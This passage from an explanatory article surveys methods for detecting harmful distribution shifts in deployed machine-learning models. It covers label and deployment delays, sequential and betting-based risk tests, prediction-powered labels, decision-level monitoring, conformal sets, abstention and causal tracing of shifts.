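Label delay accounts for ten of the 35 days between the two alarms on the slow rise. The other 25 are there because the error rate grows by only 0.05 points a day, a quarter as fast as the share of unusual inputs.

An input alarm works well when the response is cheap, such as having staff check more cases for a week. It may also be the only option when labels never arrive, as with comments that moderation software approves and nobody reviews. A loss alarm is usually better when each alarm leads to retraining or a shutdown, because false alarms are then expensive.

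### What delays cost at a bank

*On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, by Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, studies a model that accepts or refuses transactions at the bank BGL BNP Paribas. Labels typically arrive after ten days, and checking and installing a new model takes another 28. The researchers built a stand-in for the bank's model and replayed 1.09 million transactions from a 5.6-year period through it. They retrained the stand-in either on a fixed schedule or whenever a detector signalled drift.

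They scored predictions by Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. The best strategy scored 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them. A difference of 0.01 corresponded to about 3,000 transactions, so this drop of 0.0038 corresponds to about 1,100. The benefit of retraining was also small, and ignoring the delays overstated it by up to 40%.

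Loss alarms were most useful when the bank could retrain often. One error-based detector did better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did with 136. A fixed schedule was best with seven retrainings or fewer. Only one of the three input-based detectors ever produced one of the best combinations of score and number of retrainings.

Long delays can remove the benefit of retraining. On data about whether electricity prices would rise or fall, no strategy beat leaving the original model unchanged when the delays matched the bank's. But retraining after error alarms helped when labels took one day and installation took nine.

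In this study, a new model goes into use 38 days after the transaction that triggered the alarm, whichever kind of detector raised it, because retraining needs labels for the latest transactions. In the worked example, the new model would go into use on day 39 if an input alarm detected the jump and on day 40 if a loss alarm did, so the input alarm saves only one day. For the slow rise, the input alarm saves 25 days, with the new model in use on day 53 instead of day 78. After a jump, an early alarm is useful mainly for responses that need no labels, such as moving a threshold or pausing the model.

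### Testing whether the loss has risen too far

A team that checks its losses repeatedly needs a test designed for repeated checks. If it runs a new test every week and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that a team can check after every observation. It compares the expected loss before deployment, R_old, with the expected loss now, R_new:

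no harmful shift: R_new ≤ R_old + ε  
harmful shift: R_new > R_old + ε

The tolerance ε is the increase in loss the team is willing to ignore. The monitor calculates an upper confidence limit U for the old loss from held-out labelled data. After each new label, it calculates a lower confidence limit L for the new loss, and the alarm goes off when L exceeds U + ε. If there is no harmful shift, the probability that the alarm ever goes off is at most δ, which the team chooses in advance.

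In the worked example, suppose U is 10% and ε is five percentage points, so L has to exceed 15% to set off the alarm. The error rate after the jump is 17.5%, so the monitor needs enough labels to estimate it to within about 2.5 points. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related detector that has a shorter expected delay when the loss increases more, so the most harmful shifts set off the alarm soonest on average.

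The guarantee requires bounded losses and independent observations, but it allows labels to arrive late or in batches. It also allows the distribution to keep changing, but the test then uses the average loss since monitoring began, which responds slowly. If the error rate is 7.5% for 300 days and then jumps to 17.5%, the average exceeds 12.5% only after another 300 days, even when the error rate is known perfectly.

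Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way around this by starting a new test at every observation and raising the alarm when any test goes off. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ observations before a false alarm. With δ = 0.001 and 200 observations a day, the guaranteed average is only five days, although the actual interval may be much longer.

The researchers altered images and tested whether a classifier's error rate rose by more than ten percentage points. Blurring MNIST digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently raise the error rate enough to set off the alarm, but moving the digits within the frame did, even though people would see this as the mildest change. When the researchers added fog to photographs at three densities, only the densest consistently set off an alarm. These results show that the test can separate harmful from harmless shifts when labels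 are plentiful, but the images came from fixed collections and the shifts were artificial.

### Betting that the loss is too high

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) test the current expected loss instead of the average since the start. Their null hypothesis is that, at every moment, the expected loss given everything observed so far is at most ε, a fixed limit on the loss, such as 10%, rather than a permitted increase.

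The test works like a series of bets that the loss exceeds the limit. The bettor starts with a wealth M of 1, and after each case with loss z,

M(new) = M(old) × (1 + λ(z − ε))

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before z is known. Let ε = 0.1 and λ = 2. An error (z = 1) multiplies the wealth by 2.8, and a correct prediction (z = 0) multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 10 is then at most one in ten, so an alarm set at 10 has at most a 10% chance of ever being false. More generally, the alarm level is 1/δ. If the error rate is 30%, the wealth typically reaches 10 after about 15 cases.

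This test can also be slow after a long period with few errors. After 100 cases with five errors, the wealth is about one ten-millionth. If the error rate then rose to 30%, the wealth would take about another 120 cases to reach 10. Timans and colleagues limit this problem by basing the bet on recent losses and setting it to zero when those losses average less than ε. They still expect slower detection of shifts that begin later.

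The guarantee holds under any kind of shift and doesn't require independent cases, but it does require bounded losses and a label after each prediction. In tests with gradually increasing numbers of foreign images, a simple running average tracked the true loss well but gave many false alarms. The betting test's guarantee held, but its alarms came later. On satellite images, where the shift came from real changes in land use over five years, the betting test was the fastest of the methods with a guarantee.

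The researchers ran the test on many decision thresholds at once. If the test rejects only some of them, the team can switch to one it didn't reject. If it rejects all of them, no threshold keeps the loss within the limit and the model needs an update. But the false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a team that keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

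### A few true labels and many made by a model

When labels are expensive, a second model can supply more of them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine such labels with a small number of true ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

estimated loss = average loss by model-made labels on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − loss by model-made labels) on labelled cases

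Suppose the second model labels 1,500 unlabelled cases, and the monitored model's error rate by those labels is 12%. On 100 cases with true labels, the monitored model's error rate is 17% by the true labels and 13% by the second model's. Adding the 4-point difference to 12% gives an estimate of 16%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, but a better second model makes it less variable.

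As in the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the hypothesis is that the average loss since the start has not risen by more than a tolerance, and the false-alarm probability is at most δ. The guarantee holds regardless of the second model's quality, but it requires some true labels in every round, from cases that represent all the inputs. If people label only the easy cases, the correction will be wrong.

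Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 model-generated labels per step and set δ to 0.25, a false-alarm rate that is too high for most purposes. The image shift in the table was a gradual increase in noise. The language-model test used a small model that began to receive harder questions at step 200.

| Test | Loss passed the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
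|---|---|---|---|
| Images | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Language-model answers | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

The extra labels cut the delay by about 20% on images and 12% on the language model's answers. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm on the images during the test. On the language model's answers, replacing the weakest labelling model with the strongest moved the average alarm from about step 509 to step 450. Even with the strongest model, most of the delay remained, and the method still has to wait for true labels if those also arrive late.

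### When the decision is out of date

Loss can rise even when no other decision would be better. Suppose a shop has 100 shelf places, gives 50 to each of two products, and loses 1 for each customer it can't serve.

| Demand for the two products | Loss with 50 places each | Loss with the best split | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 110 and 110 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 70 and 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

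When demand rises to 110 for each product, a loss monitor would raise an alarm, but no other split would reduce the loss. When demand changes to 70 and 30, the loss stays at 20, so a loss monitor would not raise an alarm, even though a new split would meet all the demand.

Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, introduce a test called RADAR that measures this excess loss directly. Its hypothesis is that the current decision costs at most τ more than the best available decision under present conditions. The method has three steps:

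1. It estimates how the decision-maker weighed different goals, such as cost and speed, by finding weights that make the original decision optimal.
2. It uses half of the recent data to find the best decision under those weights.
3. It compares the old and new decisions on the other half, so that the new decision gets no unfair advantage from data used to choose it.

With large samples, the test's false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level if the form of the objective is correct and the weights are known well enough. If several sets of weights explain the old decision equally well but disagree about whether it is still adequate, more data from the new period can't settle the question. The test is designed for a single comparison. Zheng and colleagues extend it to repeated monitoring but leave explicit control of false alarms across repeated checks to future work.

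RADAR was tested on a shop that divides capacity between clothing, footwear and accessories, with product images representing demand. The harmless shift changed the kinds of clothing in the images but not the demand for each group. The harmful shift changed the best division of capacity but hardly changed the loss from the old division. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 50 repetitions with each shift near its full size.

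| What the test compares | Alarms, harmless shift | Alarms, harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| Current decision with the best one (RADAR) | 6% | 68% |
| Whole distribution of inputs | 100% | 66% |
| Average input | 100% | 14% |
| Loss from the current decision | 6% | 4% |

The loss monitor did so poorly partly because the researchers designed the harmful shift to leave the loss almost unchanged. When the shift was two-thirds as large, RADAR detected it in only 38% of repetitions, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that a decision is still good.

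Zheng and colleagues also applied the test to past data from Atlanta, where a December 2011 police plan grouped 78 patrol areas into six zones. An input monitor exceeded its alarm level at every check, while RADAR stayed well below its alarm level until June 2016. The department replaced the plan in March 2019, which cut the imbalance in workload by 43% and response times to urgent calls by 5.8%. RADAR's alarm may have come early enough to be useful, but nobody knows when the old plan first became inadequate, and the police never received the alarm.

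### Keeping losses down with larger sets of answers

Until a new model is ready, the old one can give several possible answers. Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that includes the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, as long as new cases resemble past ones. For a "mask" search, the set might contain both costumes and face coverings.

A shift breaks that guarantee, so Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed adjusting the size of the set after every case. Timans and colleagues describe the update, in a form that later researchers extended to other bounded losses, as

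ψ(new) = ψ(old) + γ(z − ε)

A larger ψ gives a larger set. The loss z is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 if it included it, ε is the target share of misses, and γ is the step size. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss raises ψ by 0.045 and each hit lowers it by 0.005. One miss cancels nine hits, so ψ stays level only when 10% of the sets miss.

Adding up all the updates over T cases shows why this works under any kind of shift:

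average loss − ε = (final ψ − first ψ) / (γT)

If ψ changes by at most 1 over 1,000 cases, the right-hand side is at most 1 / (0.05 × 1,000) = 0.02, so between 8% and 12% of the sets miss. With a larger γ, the sets adapt faster but change size more erratically.

This controls only a long-run average. The sets could miss most cases in the week after a jump and offset this by missing fewer later, or they could miss far more often for one group of customers than for another. The update also needs labels, so if labels arrive ten days late, the sets don't begin to grow until ten days after the jump. The sets also become less useful as they grow. A search page can still show two kinds of mask, but a set containing both "accept" and "refuse" doesn't help a bank decide what to do with a payment.

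### Keeping losses down by leaving cases unanswered

The system can also abstain, leaving a case to a person when the risk of an error looks too high. Saeed and colleagues estimate this risk from signals such as the gap between the two most likely options. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off that gives 90% confidence that the error rate among answered cases is below a target. That guarantee applies only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, so for unfamiliar shifts they measure how often the error rate exceeds the target.

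The next table shows their results on nine kinds of shifted data, with a target error rate of 10% and three training runs of each model.

| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Share answered | Error rate among answers | Tests above the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36% | 33% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 60% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |

For every 100 cases, abstaining with the smaller model prevents roughly 34 wrong answers and leaves 67 cases unanswered. Abstaining is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as no answer. For the larger model, a wrong answer must do about 2.5 times as much harm, because the model makes fewer errors.

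With a stricter target of 5%, the smaller model answered none of the shifted cases and the larger one answered 1.4%, mostly because there were too few labelled cases to prove that any cut-off was safe. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that every possible answer was wrong, both models still answered about 60% of the cases instead of abstaining.

Saeed and colleagues applied a stricter cut-off to inputs that looked unfamiliar, but this hardly changed the results. A simpler version without this step exceeded the target in five tests with the smaller model and three with the larger one. The choice of risk signal mattered more. With the smaller model, a cut-off based only on the highest probability exceeded the target in 15 of 27 tests.

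### Tracing a shift to its source

An alarm alone isn't enough to decide whether to retrain the model or repair its input data. If a failed job has left a table of customer activity half empty, retraining would fit the model to the faulty data. In one incident at Cloudflare, engineers first suspected an attack, but the cause was a change in database permissions.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that teams draw a map of what affects what, both inside the system and in the outside world. In its example, a company predicts which customers are about to leave and chooses promotions to send them. Customers' ages and habits affect their activity, software turns activity logs into model inputs, and the models turn those inputs into a risk score and a ranking of promotions.

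Suppose the ranking of promotions suddenly changes. The team works backwards through the map:

1. It finds the part of the system where the change began. If the inputs describing customer activity have changed too, the team that runs the data software investigates before the team that runs the model.
2. It looks inside that part for a cause, such as errors in reading the logs, out-of-date tables or a change in code.
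3. If it finds no internal fault, it checks whether something outside could explain the change, such as a different mix of customers or a service outage.

At each step, the team separates a change in a cause from a change in how that cause affects the next variable, much like the earlier split of a change in average loss. If the share of younger customers grows while each age group stays as active as before, the customer mix explains the change in activity. If the mix stays the same but recorded activity falls, the cause could be a logging fault or a real change in habits.

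When several things change at once, a statistical method can divide the shift among them by swapping old and new versions of each link in the map and measuring how much each swap contributes. The result may still be unclear if the contributions are spread widely or the map leaves out the true cause. Leest and colleagues propose the method alongside a research agenda, and they illustrate it with invented scenarios rather than tests on a working system. A team would also have to update the map as its software changes.
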